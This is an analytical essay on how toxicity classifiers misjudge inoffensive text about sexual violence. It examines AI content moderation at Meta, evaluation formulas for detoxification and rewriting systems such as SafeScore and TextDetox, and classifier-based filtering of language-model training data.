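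The bar on recommendation could also affect text. Meta's policy allows a warning screen on detailed written accounts of non-consensual sexual touching shared in support of the survivor. Both people and automated systems can apply "Mark as Sensitive" screens. If Meta uses the same screen for written accounts, a classifier could shrink the audience for a survivor's story without anyone deciding that the story was offensive. A warning is a much better response to a survivor's disclosure than removal, but only if it doesn't also limit who sees the post.

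### Meta's shift to AI moderation

Meta is handing more of these decisions to language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that the company would soon rely less on outside contractors. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the *Financial Times*, language models now handle about half of the review requests that once went to people, and Meta plans to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content. Meta says that in its tests, the models make 13 percent fewer enforcement mistakes than people and find 10 percent more real violations.

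Some employees describe the change very differently. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays a *Guardian* report in which staff say that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have lost half their staff, which makes mistakes harder to correct. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* also mentions internal complaints that the models blocked or hid harmless content.

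Users' stories are harder to interpret. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person hear appeals. But Meta says it banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about using older tools, not the new models. These cases show how much a wrong decision can harm a user, but they aren't evidence against the new models, and none concerns sexual violence.

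The employees' account is consistent with Meta's figure, because the figure is an average across subjects. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on posts about sexual violence, and the models made 870 on the same posts, 150 of them on that subject. The models would have made 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but three times as many on sexual violence. They could equally have made fewer on that subject too, since Meta's public statement has no breakdown by subject. It also omits how many mistakes people make, so 13 percent fewer could still be a great many. The employees mostly hear about decisions that went wrong, so they can't say how common such decisions are.

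Several rounds of human reviewers got both bus videos wrong, which suggests that the models don't have to be very accurate to do better. But the models could make the same mistakes, since Meta trained them partly on human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals, according to heise. In both bus cases, reviewers upheld the removals on appeal, and a model trained on decisions like those would learn to remove such posts.

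## Judging a rewriting system with an offensiveness classifier

Researchers also use offensiveness classifiers to decide whether a rewriting system works. If the classifier flags inoffensive text about rape, a system that keeps the subject gets a lower score than one that drops it. The study that reported the flag on the sentence about rape victims evaluated its own systems with such a classifier.

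### One classifier at every stage

Atwell and colleagues wanted to rewrite offensive Reddit comments as inoffensive ones, as an alternative to deleting them. They collected new comments from forums about politics, personal views, general questions and gender rights, and classified each one with the BERT model they had trained on OLID. They kept the comments that the classifier labelled offensive and that Reddit's moderators later removed, as long as the post or comment being answered was still online. This left about 5,800 comments. Removal alone didn't reliably show that a comment was offensive, because more than 60 percent of removed comments seemed to have broken a forum's own rules without being offensive.

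Three sociolinguists then went through these by hand. They discarded comments that were already inoffensive or that they couldn't rewrite without changing the writer's intent, and rewrote the other 1,981. Sometimes they changed only a few words, and sometimes they rewrote the whole comment. For example, a call to drag a politician out of his home and put him on trial became "Peaceful protest won't work. Protesters should go for a public trial".

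The same BERT classifier labelled 68 percent of the experts' rewrites inoffensive. The researchers thought the true figure was probably higher, because the classifier can flag inoffensive comments about sensitive subjects, such as the sentence about rape victims.

They used 80 percent of the pairs to train language models to rewrite comments, and tested the models on about 198 comments. The table gives each model's SafeScore, the share of its rewrites labelled inoffensive, and its BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words the rewrites share with the originals.

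| Rewrites by | SafeScore | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 68% | 60.1 |
| BART | 44.7% | 76.2 |
| T5 | 51.3% | 74.8 |
| DialoGPT (the baseline) | 66.3% | 45.3 |
| DialoGPT with discourse relations | 67.7% | 49.6 |

BART and T5 stayed so close to the original comments that they often left the offence in. DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit conversations, changed the comments much more. The researchers' own contribution was to give DialoGPT labels for "discourse relations", such as cause or contrast, that connect the parts of a comment to each other and to the text it answers. The best of the nine versions they tried beat the baseline's SafeScore by 1.4 points, or about three comments in the test set. The other eight scored below the baseline, so the gain may well be due to chance.

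The labels did seem to help with meaning. One of the experts compared the baseline's rewrites of 100 comments with the best model's, in shuffled order. The expert thought the best model kept the meaning better in 48 cases and the baseline in 36, and preferred the best model overall by 40 to 29. The rest were ties. If the expert had no preference, a gap at least as wide as either of these would still turn up nearly a quarter of the time. The best model's advantage on meaning was larger, at 56 to 30 percent, for comments that contained discourse relations.

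The classifier provided the study's only direct measure of offence. Nobody asked the expert whether the rewrites were still offensive, though the overall preference may partly reflect how offensive they were.

### What a SafeScore of 66.3 percent could mean

A rewrite raises the SafeScore if it is clean and the classifier lets it pass, or if it is offensive and the classifier misses it. Let r be the share of rewrites that are still offensive, f the classifier's false positive rate on the clean ones, and s its recall on the offensive ones. Then:

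SafeScore = (1 − r)(1 − f) + r(1 − s)

Rearranged to find the share that is still offensive, this becomes:

r = (1 − f − SafeScore) / (s − f)

Atwell and colleagues didn't measure f or s on the rewrites. The next table assumes a recall of 90 percent and shows how much offence the published scores would imply at three false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Experts: still offensive | Baseline: still offensive | Best model: still offensive |
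|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | 29.6% | 27.9% |
| 20% | 17.1% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 32% | 0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

A SafeScore of 66.3 percent could therefore mean that the baseline left either about 3 percent or about 30 percent of comments offensive. The 32 percent in the last row is the rate if every expert rewrite was inoffensive and therefore every flag on those rewrites was wrong.

That is probably too generous to the experts. One of their published rewrites is "You can't do anything because you're not competent", which is politer than the original but still an insult. But people whose task was to remove offence are unlikely to have left it in more than a quarter of their rewrites, so a false positive rate of 10 percent looks too low.

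The researchers reasonably suspect that more than 68 percent of the experts' rewrites were inoffensive, but false positives alone don't establish this, because the classifier also misses some offence. The best model in the original OLID study had a recall of 63 percent and a false positive rate of 6.9 percent. At those rates, a SafeScore of 68 percent would mean that only 55 percent of the experts' rewrites were inoffensive. This is hard to believe, and suggests that error rates on OLID's tweets don't carry over to rewritten Reddit comments.

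### Deleting the subject to raise the score

The classifier's false positive rate depends on what the rewrites talk about, and a rewriting system can change the subject. The SafeScore can therefore rank systems incorrectly, which it wouldn't do if the rate were the same for every system.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of the comments concern a sensitive subject. The classifier flags 80 percent of clean rewrites that keep the subject and 5 percent of all other clean rewrites. Two systems remove all offensive content. One is faithful and always keeps the subject, while the other deletes it from half of the comments that mention it.

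| | Faithful system | Deleting system |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that still mention the subject | 30% | 15% |
| Rewrites still offensive | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 27.5% | 16.25% |
| SafeScore | 72.5% | 83.8% |

The deleting system scores 11 points higher without removing any more offence.

To correct the scores for false positives, an evaluator would need a separate false positive rate for each system, and people would have to read that system's rewrites to measure it. If she instead applies the faithful system's rate of 27.5 percent to both, the deleting system's corrected share of offensive comments comes out at −18 percent, which is impossible. If she uses the deleting system's rate of 16.25 percent for both, the faithful system appears to have left 15 percent of its comments offensive when it left none.

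By the same arithmetic, the deleting system could leave 15 percent of its comments really offensive and still get the same score as the faithful one, because of the classifier's error.

Rewriting models sometimes change a comment's meaning. In one of Atwell and colleagues' examples, the original comment accuses Republicans of inventing stories to justify their hatred of other people. The baseline's rewrite accuses Democrats instead. The best model's rewrite, "Republicans create their own narratives to justify themselves", drops the hatred. The baseline also turns a comment calling somebody soft into "Youre being so rude". A classifier that receives only the rewrite can't detect these changes.

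None of the published examples concerns rape, and two thirds of the comments came from political forums, so sensitive subjects probably made up less than 30 percent of this dataset. The effect on the study's ranking may have been small. But both DialoGPT models changed the wording more than the experts did, as their lower BLEU scores show. If the models also dropped more sensitive words, their false positive rate was lower than the experts', and a SafeScore close to the experts' would mean that more of the models' rewrites were still offensive.

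The consequences would be worse in real use. If the classifier flags the sentence about rape victims, the system will try to fix a sentence that has nothing wrong with it, and removing the word "rape" is an easy way to avoid the flag. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, argue that such tools should only suggest changes and leave the final choice to the writer. A survivor could then reject a rewrite that removed her mention of rape.

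### Why checking the comments by hand doesn't fix the score

Atwell and colleagues write that their manual annotation "eliminates any false positive bias that the classifier may have". This is largely true of the dataset. The experts discarded nearly two thirds of the comments they received, including any that the classifier had flagged wrongly. (The study doesn't say how many were inoffensive and how many were impossible to rewrite, so the classifier's precision remains unknown.)

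The SafeScore can count a perfect rewrite as a failure. For example, an expert would keep the invented comment "You idiot, a rape victim should not be the one to blame" in the dataset because it contains an insult, and would rewrite it by deleting "You idiot". The classifier wrongly flags the remaining sentence, "A rape victim should not be the one to blame", as offensive.

Choosing the comments with the same classifier makes such cases more common. Suppose 10 percent of offensive comments concern a sensitive subject, and the classifier catches 95 percent of these, because a word like "rape" adds to the score, but only 60 percent of other offensive comments. Sensitive subjects then make up 15 percent of the comments it selects. The experts can't correct this, since all of these comments are offensive. A good rewrite of a comment on a sensitive subject removes the insult but keeps the word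 that helped get the comment selected.

Selecting comments with the classifier also excludes offence that it can't detect. The comment about a woman who went to a man's room at midnight contains no harsh words, so it might never reach the experts. If a rewriting system turned an open insult into veiled blame of that kind, the classifier would probably label the result inoffensive, and the rewrite would count as a success.

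Using one classifier both to sort posts and to score their rewrites keeps the scores consistent. Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, had no human rewrites to learn from or compare with. They sorted posts from Twitter and Reddit with an existing hate speech classifier, and said that a fair comparison required scoring the results with the same one. A different classifier would have counted some of the originals as inoffensive before anyone rewrote them. But when the same classifier does both jobs, a word it misjudges affects both the choice of posts and the scores of the rewrites.

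Their system reached 99.5 percent on Reddit and 99.6 percent on Twitter. It often did so by replacing every swear word with the same harmless word, which produced sentences such as "life is so big cheap to some people". When the researchers removed the two components meant to preserve content, the score on Twitter rose to 100 percent, but similarity to the original fell from 0.947 to 0.876, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 163 to 752. Melnyk and colleagues point out that a system could score well by outputting a single harmless keyword.

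In the later paper *Contextual Text Style Transfer*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2020) wanted rewrites to fit the surrounding paragraph, but they also found their offensive Reddit sentences by classifying each sentence, and then paid crowdworkers to rewrite them.

### Multiplying three scores together

A style classifier isn't enough to judge a rewrite. In *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2022) say that a good rewrite has the new style, keeps the content and reads as if a person wrote it. They also warn that automatic measures of these qualities often misrepresent how good a rewrite is. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) adds that studies use different measures and that the choice of measures may be arbitrary.

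TextDetox, a competition for rewriting systems, gave the field a shared formula. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, describe the first edition, which used 600 test sentences in each of nine languages. The score for each rewrite is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the rewrite is not toxic
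- the similarity between the original and the rewrite, which another model calculates from lists of numbers that represent their meanings
- ChrF, which measures how many short strings of letters the rewrite shares with a human-written reference

A system's joint score is the average of these products. Because the numbers multiply, a rewrite that fails badly on any one of them gets a low score.

This reduces the gain from deleting a sensitive subject, but perhaps doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a clean rewrite keeps the subject and scores 0.2 on the classifier and 0.9 on similarity. Leaving ChrF aside, the product is 0.18. If deleting the subject raises the classifier score to 0.95, the product rises too unless similarity falls below about 0.19. Similarity rarely falls that far. Human raters found that one team's German system preserved the meaning of only about 1 sentence in 100, yet its average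 similarity was still 0.222. ChrF also drops when a system deletes words that the reference keeps, but the drop would have to be very large to cancel the gain.

Deleting the sensitive subject is sometimes acceptable. A screenshot of the raters' task includes the sentence "He deserves every beating and rape he will be subjected to." Any inoffensive version would lose most of the writer's meaning. The competition's instructions let annotators skip sentences like this, and its definition of toxicity centres on vulgar and profane language, so its results mostly show how well systems remove swearing.

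### How the scores compare with human ratings

The organisers of the 2024 competition also paid crowdworkers to rate rewrites of 100 sentences per language. Raters said which of two texts was more toxic, whether the rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was fluent. The organisers multiplied the three ratings in the same way and based the final ranking on them. The table shows some of the English results.

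| Rewrites by | Classifier | Similarity | ChrF | Automatic joint score | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team cake | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.542 | 0.407 | 0.907 |
| Human references | 0.864 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.711 | 0.884 |
| Team SmurfCat | 0.934 | 0.886 | 0.706 | 0.601 | 0.832 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

Raters ranked Team cake, which used the chatbot Kimi, first in English. But its automatic score was lower than that of a program that deletes every word on a list of 3,390 obscenities.

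The classifier rated Team cake far above the deletion program, so it did not cause this result. The program scored higher on the other two measures because a sentence with one word missing still closely resembles the original and the reference. Raters found that Team cake kept the meaning in 94 percent of cases and the program in 63 percent.

The full English table supports this reading. Across 20 systems, including the organisers' baselines, the classifier's toxicity ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the raters' ranking. The correlation between automatic and human rankings was slightly negative for similarity and only about 0.15 for the joint score. So the classifier was the most useful part of the formula for English swearing, and the measures meant to check that meaning was preserved did badly.

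The classifier gave the human-written references an average non-toxic probability of 0.266 in Chinese and 0.367 in Hindi, while raters gave the same references 0.963 and 0.975. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because raters only had to find the rewrite less toxic than the original, but a gap this wide means the classifier misjudged many clean rewrites.

The highest classifier score in Chinese, 0.661, went to a baseline that translated each sentence into English, rewrote it and translated it back. Raters thought the baseline kept the meaning in 60 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent for the references. This resembles the invented example, in which the system that loses more of the content gets the better score.

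Subject words could explain part of the Chinese result. The comments came from a collection about gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues, and the organisers kept only those that an earlier toxicity classifier scored above 0.978. The classifier that scored the rewrites was trained on other comments from the same collection. But the organisers didn't trace its errors to particular words. The Hindi references also scored badly, even though people rather than a classifier had labelled the original posts as offensive, so selection by classifier can't be the whole explanation.

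Some teams also used the competition's classifier to build their systems. Team SmurfCat's model wrote several versions of each sentence and picked one using the organisers' classifier and similarity model. It had the best average automatic score. In German, the classifier gave SmurfCat 0.921 and SomethingAwful only 0.799, but raters favoured SomethingAwful on toxicity, giving it 0.898 and SmurfCat 0.856. In English, though, SmurfCat did well with the raters on toxicity too, so a system that chooses rewrites by their automatic scores can still do well with raters.

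### Scoring a rewrite against a human one

The 2025 edition of TextDetox changed all three measures. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* that the toxicity score now depends on how the classifier rates the original and the human reference as well as the rewrite. A rewrite gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the original, and 1 if it is rated less toxic than the reference.

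This matters a lot for sensitive subjects. The table uses invented probabilities for rewrites of a comment about rape. The original gets 0.10. The human reference is inoffensive and keeps the subject, but it gets only 0.25.

| Rewrite | Classifier's probability that it is not toxic | 2024 toxicity score | 2025 toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, keeps the subject | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Clean, deletes the subject | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
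| Keeps the subject and a mild insult | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |

Under the 2025 rule, deleting the subject doesn't improve the system's toxicity score, because the classifier penalises the reference as unfairly as it does the faithful rewrite. The faithful rewrite then scores higher on similarity. But as the last row shows, when the classifier wrongly gives the reference a bad score, the bar is so low that a rewrite containing an insult can also get full marks.

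The rule also works only if the reference keeps the subject. For new languages, the organisers told reference writers to delete toxic words only when they couldn't rephrase them, which should help keep it.

The similarity score now compares the rewrite with the reference as well as the original. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, gives the weights as 0.6 for the reference and 0.4 for the original. For fluency, the organisers replaced ChrF with XCOMET, a model for judging translations. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which used ChrF to stay consistent with the 2024 competition, called it a coarse approximation of fluency.

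On the same nine languages, the average score for the human references rose from 0.608 in 2024 to 0.854 in 2025, and the score for the Chinese references rose from 0.201 to 0.850. Some of this increase is automatic, because a reference now gets a toxicity score relative to itself.

The new formula also gives much higher scores to systems that change nothing. Copying every sentence unchanged scored 0.126 on average in 2024 and 0.475 in 2025, when the best team scored 0.685. In Amharic, copying scored 0.461 and the team with the best overall average scored 0.446. A score of 0.46 is therefore weak evidence that a system has removed any offence.

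Protasov and colleagues, some of whom organised the competition, tested both formulas against the 2024 human ratings of about 16,600 rewrites. In all nine languages, the 2024 joint score matched the ratings less closely than either of two newer combinations. The relative toxicity score did better than the plain classifier probability in every language except English. Protasov and colleagues say a weakness of the plain probability is that it depends on one classifier's biases, and they expect the comparison with a reference to reduce this dependence.

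The results for meaning and fluency were less encouraging. In five languages, a score based only on similarity to the original matched the raters better than the new weighted version. ChrF had almost no correlation with fluency ratings in five languages, including English. XCOMET did better, but its correlations ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. These results don't support the claim in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that XCOMET's agreement with human fluency ratings is near-perfect.

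Language models can also act as judges. Protasov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini matched the toxicity ratings well in all nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which the relative classifier score beat every language model used without further training. A small Llama model that they trained on human ratings did best in five languages.

The 2025 organisers used a Llama model of this kind for a second ranking, in place of new human ratings. In that ranking, several systems scored higher than human rewriters in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. These scores deserve some caution because the model was trained on ratings from people who had only compared each rewrite with its original, so a rewrite that is merely less insulting can count as a success. Its training data also included no Hebrew ratings. For fluency, none of the language models the organisers tried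 had a correlation above 0.35 with the human ratings.

Classifiers still help to choose the test sentences. For the new French set, the organisers started with Reddit sentences that Perspective had scored at 50 or more out of 100, and comments from a Jigsaw competition. They then used a language model to discard sentences it labelled impossible to rewrite, which removed about half of the most toxic Reddit sentences. For Hebrew, they kept only comments that a language model had labelled explicitly offensive. Veiled victim-blaming would probably not pass either filter.

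Neither year's results separate sentences about sexual violence from the rest. To test whether the scores penalize faithful rewrites on that subject, researchers would need human ratings of offence and meaning for those sentences alone.

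## Toxicity scores as a target for language models and their training data

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to check how often a language model writes toxic text and to choose its training data. As a model writes less toxic text, false positives make up a growing share of the flags on its output, even if the classifier stays the same.

### Why most flags become wrong as a model improves

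Suppose a developer scores 1,000 outputs from each version of a model, using a classifier with 90 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate. The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.

| Toxic outputs | Toxic outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| 20 | 18 | 19.6 | 37.6 | 52% |
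| 5 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 24.4 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

When toxic outputs fall from 100 to 5, a drop of 95 percent, flags fall by only 77 percent. Eliminating the last five toxic outputs would reduce the flags only from 24.4 to 20, whereas avoiding every subject behind the false positives could reduce them to 4.5 and leave the model exactly as toxic. A developer who keeps trying to reduce the flags therefore has a reason to stop the model from discussing subjects such as rape.

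RealToxicityPrompts, a common benchmark, gives even more weight to occasional classifier errors. A model generates 25 continuations of each of many text openings, and fails on an opening if Perspective scores any of the 25 above 0.5. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless continuations, and its errors were independent, a model that never generated anything toxic would still fail on about 40 percent of the openings (1 − 0.98²⁵).

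### DeepMind's test of three methods

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found this pattern in real models. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways to make it less toxic:

- Filtering the training data: they scored C4's documents with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents.
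- Filtering the output: the model wrote up to four continuations, and the system returned the first one that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the one with the lowest score.
- Steering: a method called PPLM adjusted the model's internal numbers as it wrote, towards text that a small classifier rated non-toxic, while limiting how far its predictions moved from the original ones.

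The table gives the share of openings on which each version failed.

| Version | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filtering | 31% | 5% |
| All three methods | 8% | 1% |

Part of this progress was real. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per version, and the average toxicity rating fell along with the Perspective scores.

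But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification methods became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives. The evidence for the version with all three methods is very limited, because only three of its rated texts scored that high.

Such flags were also rare. If errors were independent, failing on 1 percent of non-toxic openings would mean that Perspective flagged about 1 continuation in 2,500. So the researchers had to deliberately select high-scoring texts in order to study them.

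Some of the false positives have no obvious cause. A description of a Belgian-style beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95. Others fit the familiar pattern in which identity terms raise the score. Of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 4.1 percent contained "gay", compared with 0.7 percent of all its outputs. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2 percent of the outputs above 0.5 contained it. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9 percent of the original model's flagged outputs to 11.7 percent of the filtered model's.

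This increase doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. The share would have risen by the same amount if the number of flagged outputs containing "gay" had stayed the same while the total number of flags fell by 86 percent. Some of these flags also appear to have been correct. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations as a rough check and judged 34 percent to be toxic, 32 percent to be false positives, and the rest to be unclear.

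An example from Welbl and colleagues, who didn't count words for sexual violence, shows that the subject can be hard for human raters too. The text sarcastically demands that the law punish brutal rapes with only 364 days in prison, then complains that not enough has been done to protect women. Three raters judged the machine-written part non-toxic, three were unsure, and one called it very toxic. The instructions didn't make clear whether raters should count neutral reports of crime, or quotations of toxic text, as toxic. Human ratings are a better standard than Perspective's scores, but they are least reliable for the kinds of text that classifiers also get wrong.

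### What the detoxified models lost

A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts each successive word fragment in a text. Filtering the training data at 0.05 raised the loss by 34 percent on documents that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, and by 7 percent on those below 0.1. The filtered model gave the correct next fragment, on a geometric average, about 41 percent of the probability that the original model gave it in the high-scoring documents, and about 84 percent in the low-scoring ones.

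A higher loss on toxic documents is partly what a developer wants, since a model that predicts insults badly will also write fewer of them. But Perspective also gave high scores to some harmless documents, and the 34 percent figure doesn't separate these from the toxic ones.

Welbl and colleagues also measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about people, which provide a cleaner test because they are rarely toxic. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. After filtering, its predictions got worse for both, but more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans.

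Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a larger difference when they applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With PPLM, one of the four, the model's perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in English associated with white Americans and 4.3-fold on those with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers had used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from both sets. This also removed any harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged, so the real gap could be wider.

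Stronger detoxification widened such gaps. GeDi, a detoxification method with adjustable strength, combines the main model's predictions with those of a smaller one. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on their equivalents in white-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400.

Xu and colleagues blame the same kind of imbalance in the training comments that Dixon and colleagues found for identity terms. In addition, annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic.

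One of their examples, which comes close to the subject of sexual violence, opens with someone confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman. GPT-2 with GeDi continued it with "so I said that she shouldn't wear". The text ends there, but it has already moved from the man's behaviour to the woman's clothes. A single continuation proves little, but it suggests how a model could learn to avoid harsh words and still drift towards blaming the victim.

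### How filtering removes a subject along with the abuse

C4's makers had already removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms, regardless of its meaning in context. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of the problem from a collection of historical newspapers, where "bitch" was common but always referred to female dogs or other animals.

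Filtering by classifier can remove even more, because developers may set the threshold much lower than a moderator would. A Perspective threshold of 0.05 removed 78 percent of C4's documents, although only 0.6 percent of the documents scored 0.5 or more. Even the inoffensive sentences in Hede and colleagues' one-word tests scored above 0.1 on average, so a threshold of 0.05 is bound to remove a lot of ordinary text. Welbl and colleagues warn that such a low threshold could undo Jigsaw's corrections for bias, which mainly affect higher scores.

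Developers still filter training data in this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content from the text used to train the language model Beam. Depending on its definition, that phrase could cover both pornography and a survivor's detailed account of an assault.

Old texts reveal some of these errors because their style is so unlike the comments that classifiers learn from. Arnett and colleagues wanted to train models on books and newspapers that are out of copyright, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They ran an existing toxicity classifier on a sample and published some of the texts with the highest scores:

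- A newspaper report of a man who cut his own throat and then his mother's scored 0.99.
- A passage from the Bible about which foods are forbidden, including the rule against cooking a young goat in its mother's milk, also scored 0.99.
- An account of French church bells, with their inscriptions in capital letters, scored 0.97.

Like a modern report of a rape, the newspaper report describes violence in detail without endorsing it. The Bible passage contains no violence, and Arnett and colleagues suspect that its archaic language caused its high score. They chose these texts for their high scores, so the examples can't show how often the classifier makes such errors. But a developer who deleted everything with a high score would lose all three texts.

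### Separating topical pages from toxic ones

A filter with only two labels, safe and toxic, has no suitable label for a page about suicide prevention. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) added a third label, "topical", for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting harm. They gave GPT-4o a detailed prompt and had it label 3 million web pages from Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, and from C4 and FineWeb, which developers had already cleaned.

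| Collection | Toxic, all subjects | Topical, all subjects | Toxic, sexual | Topical, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In the two cleaned collections, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one. A million FineWeb pages would include about 9,000 toxic and 14,000 topical pages on sexual subjects. If a filter caught 90 percent of the toxic pages and wrongly removed 30 percent of the topical ones, it would delete 8,100 toxic pages and 4,200 topical ones. The sexual category doesn't measure sexual violence, because its topical pages include advice on sexual health, and a news report of a rape might count under violence instead.

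To check the labels, two experts classified 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87 percent of the GPT-4o prompt's toxic labels, and the prompt found 79 percent of the pages they considered toxic. They agreed with 80 percent of Perspective's toxic labels, but Perspective found only 51 percent of the toxic pages. Perspective handles only short texts, so the researchers split each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score, which gives a long page many chances to trigger a false positive.

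The new labels didn't eliminate the confusion between reporting harm and promoting it. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a smaller classifier that needs less computing power to run on large collections. Most of its false positives were pages that only reported hateful or violent incidents. GPT-4o made the same mistake, so HarmFormer learned some of its errors from the labels. In the category for hate and violence, 41 percent of the pages HarmFormer flagged as toxic were not toxic, compared with 8 percent in the sexual category. The 8 percent figure is encouraging, but pornography is probably much easier to recognise than an article that excuses rape.

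### Rewriting flagged text instead of deleting it

Arnett and colleagues needed to keep most of their texts because relatively little digitised historical text exists. They trained a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of discrimination: by race or origin, gender, religion and disability. A language model rewrites texts with a total of 7 or more. Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single category, stay unchanged but get a content warning.

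These rules would protect many accounts of sexual violence from rewriting. Even if the classifier wrongly gave a survivor's account the highest score for both violence and gender, the total would be 6, so the original words would stay. This protection matters because Llama 3.1, which supplied the training labels, was very sensitive to any description of violence.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) starts rewriting at a much lower level of concern. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score, which catches more unsafe text but increases false positives. A language model then rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 with added context, and turned those scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

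One published example shows how rewriting can lose facts. The original page is a factual caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation between a child and a parent about a picture "from a long time ago". The published part doesn't mention Duluth, 1920 or that people bought these postcards, and it adds trees that aren't in the caption. A similar rewrite of a report about a rape trial could leave out the evidence even if it kept the moral.

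Deletion did worse in Maini and colleagues' safety tests, though. After further training on harmless maths problems, a model that had learned from unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. One trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8 percent, and adding rewritten pages reduced that to 33.6 percent. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never encountered harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, because DeepMind measured how often a model continued ordinary web text with something toxic, not whether it complied with harmful requests.

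*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and model size to test when rewriting should begin. Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. It also answered 6.0 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 12.7 percent for a model given rewritten text from the start.

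That looks like a loss of knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. A model that received rewritten text only after 60 percent of its training scored 5.8 percent, no better than the safe-only model, and the average over seven tests varied by less than two points. TriviaQA also doesn't test knowledge about sexual violence. The two studies share several researchers and a design, so they don't independently confirm each other.

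Some rewriting projects also use one classifier for two jobs, as some of the comment-rewriting systems did. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model write several versions of each hateful text and chose the one with the highest value of

score = 0.5 × (1 − t) + 0.5 × s

where t is the toxicity score from Detoxify and s is the similarity to the original. With these equal weights, a version that deletes a sensitive subject wins whenever the toxicity score falls by more than the similarity does. The researchers trained language models on the chosen versions and then scored those models' output with Detoxify too. For GPT2-XL, the share of prompts with at least one flagged continuation fell from 54 to 18 percent on the types of hate covered in training.

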